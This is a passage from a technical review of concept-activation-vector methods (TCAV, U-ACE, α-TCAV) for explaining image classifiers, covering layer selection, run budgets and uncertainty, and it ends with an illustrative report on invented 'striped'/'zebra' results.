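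Choosing the layer with the clearest result after seeing the scores is the worst of these rules. If a concept has no effect at any of eight layers, and each layer's test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. Real layers share information and examples, so the true figure is probably lower, but still above 5%. Rahman and colleagues correct for the number of concepts, which doesn't account for a choice among layers. Jennah and colleagues' correction accounts for both because it covers all nine combinations of concept and depth.

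A correction for multiple tests can't prevent an analyst from choosing between real but conflicting results. In Nicolson and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, an analyst could easily find one layer to support a positive effect and another to support a negative one for about one in seven combinations of class and concept. Fixing the layers before computing any scores removes this choice, and reporting the results for all of them lets readers see the conflict.

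Testing every layer avoids having to choose one, but it can take a lot of compute. Nicolson and colleagues recommend using CAVs at several layers but don't say how many. Their evidence is consistent with using a few layers spread over the later part of the network, plus an earlier one if the concept is a colour, a texture or a position.

### How many runs and how many examples

Wenkmann and Garreau advise using one large random sample to get a stable direction, but averaging several smaller runs to get a stable score. Schnoor and colleagues would use one large sample for both.

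Neither recommendation comes with a universal number. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that analysts have to recalibrate budgets for each new architecture, layer or implementation, which in practice requires a small pilot. If 20 pilot runs at a layer have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the analyst wants a standard error of 0.02, the final average needs $(0.10/0.02)^2 = 25$ independent runs. At a layer with a standard deviation of 0.20, it needs 100. Since 20 runs could underestimate the true standard deviation by about a third, a careful analyst would double these numbers.

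The CAV variance is the relevant number for a direction. With differences of means and fixed concept examples, reducing it from 0.10 to 0.02 takes five times as many random examples. An SVM may never reach 0.02, because part of its variance does not shrink with $N$.

### Putting uncertainty into the explanation

An analyst can make the score itself depend on the uncertainty instead of reporting a spread next to it. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, U-ACE, in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. The analyst describes each concept in words rather than with example images, and the image-and-text network CLIP rates how well each image fits the description.

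The method then checks how well the network under study could reproduce those ratings from its own last layer before the logits. Let $\theta$ be the angle between CLIP's vectors for an image and for the concept's description, and let $\alpha$ be an angle that measures the mismatch between CLIP's ratings and the best reproduction of them. A small $\alpha$ means that the network represents the concept well. The strength of the concept in the image should then lie between $\cos(\theta + \alpha)$ and $\cos(\theta - \alpha)$, which is the range $m \pm s$ with

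$$m = \cos\theta\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\sin\alpha .$$

For example, if $\theta$ is 60 degrees and $\alpha$ is 20 degrees, the estimate is $0.47 \pm 0.30$. If $\alpha$ is 80 degrees, it is $0.09 \pm 0.85$, so the image provides almost no information about the concept.

Next, U-ACE fits a linear regression that predicts a class's logit from the estimates $m$ for all concepts. The prior for each concept's weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\lambda/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the concept's average error $s$ over the images and $\lambda$ is a constant fitted to the data. This prior pulls the weights of poorly measured concepts more strongly towards zero. If all images had the angles in the example, the prior standard deviation of the second concept's weight would be about a third of the first's. In their comparisons, Piratla and colleagues use the weight's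 estimated mean divided by its standard deviation as the importance score.

This ratio measures confidence that the weight differs from zero, not the size of the effect. Once the data outweigh the prior, using four times as many images roughly doubles the ratio, even though the network is the same.

Piratla and colleagues also repeated the estimation many times and used the spread of the results to measure error, but found that the spread reflected uncertainty poorly. Relying on repeated CAVs alone is therefore risky, since the fits can agree closely with each other and still miss the concept.

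To test the method, they explained a scene classifier with two different collections of photographs and ranked about 730 concepts for each of 50 scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ranks of important concepts differed between the collections by an average of 0.41 for TCAV and 0.19 for U-ACE. The reference explanations, based on human labels, also differed by 0.41, so some of the change may be real, and a method that changes less is not necessarily more accurate. The distance to the reference within each collection is better evidence. It was 0.09 and 0.11 for U-ACE, and 0.13 and 0.41 for TCAV.

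The comparison by Piratla and colleagues puts TCAV at a disadvantage. They computed every method's explanation at the last layer before the logits, where a single run gives each concept a TCAV score of either 0 or 1, and they ranked tied concepts alphabetically. Unless they averaged several runs, much of TCAV's ranking was just alphabetical order.

The later method closest to U-ACE is the α-TCAV of Schnoor and colleagues. It also divides an estimate by its standard deviation, but the estimate is of each input's sensitivity to an ordinary CAV. U-ACE also depends on CLIP, and Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model the gaps in CLIP's knowledge. Both methods work with one layer of one trained network, so an analyst has to report the variation between layers and model seeds separately.

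### An example report entry

The following entry uses invented numbers for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra". The first table lists the settings and the sources that support including them.

| Item | Example entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | ResNet50: last block of stage 2, last block of stage 3, second block of stage 4; chosen before computing any scores | Nicolson and colleagues recommend several layers and leave out the final block; choosing in advance follows from the risk of selective reporting |
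| Fitting method | Difference of means | Martin and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for stability |
| Concept examples | 100 per run, redrawn from a pool of 500 | Rahman and colleagues redraw them for each run |
| Random examples, $N$ | 200 per run | Wenkmann and Garreau show that stability depends on $N$, and Schnoor and colleagues that the expected score does too |
| Runs, $s$ | 30 per layer and network | Nicolson and colleagues use 30; Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating for each layer |
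| Mean and standard deviation | Both, for each layer | Kim and colleagues average over runs; Piratla and colleagues argue for reporting uncertainty |
| Null score | Mean of 30 vectors, each trained on two random sets | Nicolson and colleagues compare every score with it |
| Model seeds | Five networks, trained with seeds 1 to 5 | Jennah and colleagues found that effects can reverse after retraining |

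The second table gives the mean, standard deviation and null score for the network with seed 1, and its last column gives the lowest and highest mean among the five networks.

| Layer | Mean | Standard deviation between runs | Null score | Range of means, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, last block | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Stage 3, last block | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
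| Stage 4, second block | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.80 to 0.93 |

An analyst with only the first network would probably report a positive effect at all three layers. Even the stage 2 mean is about six standard errors above 0.5, since $0.07/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.013$. But at least one of the other networks has a mean of 0.41 there, so the stage 2 result does not generalise to the architecture. At the other two layers, stripes have a positive effect on "zebra" in all five networks.
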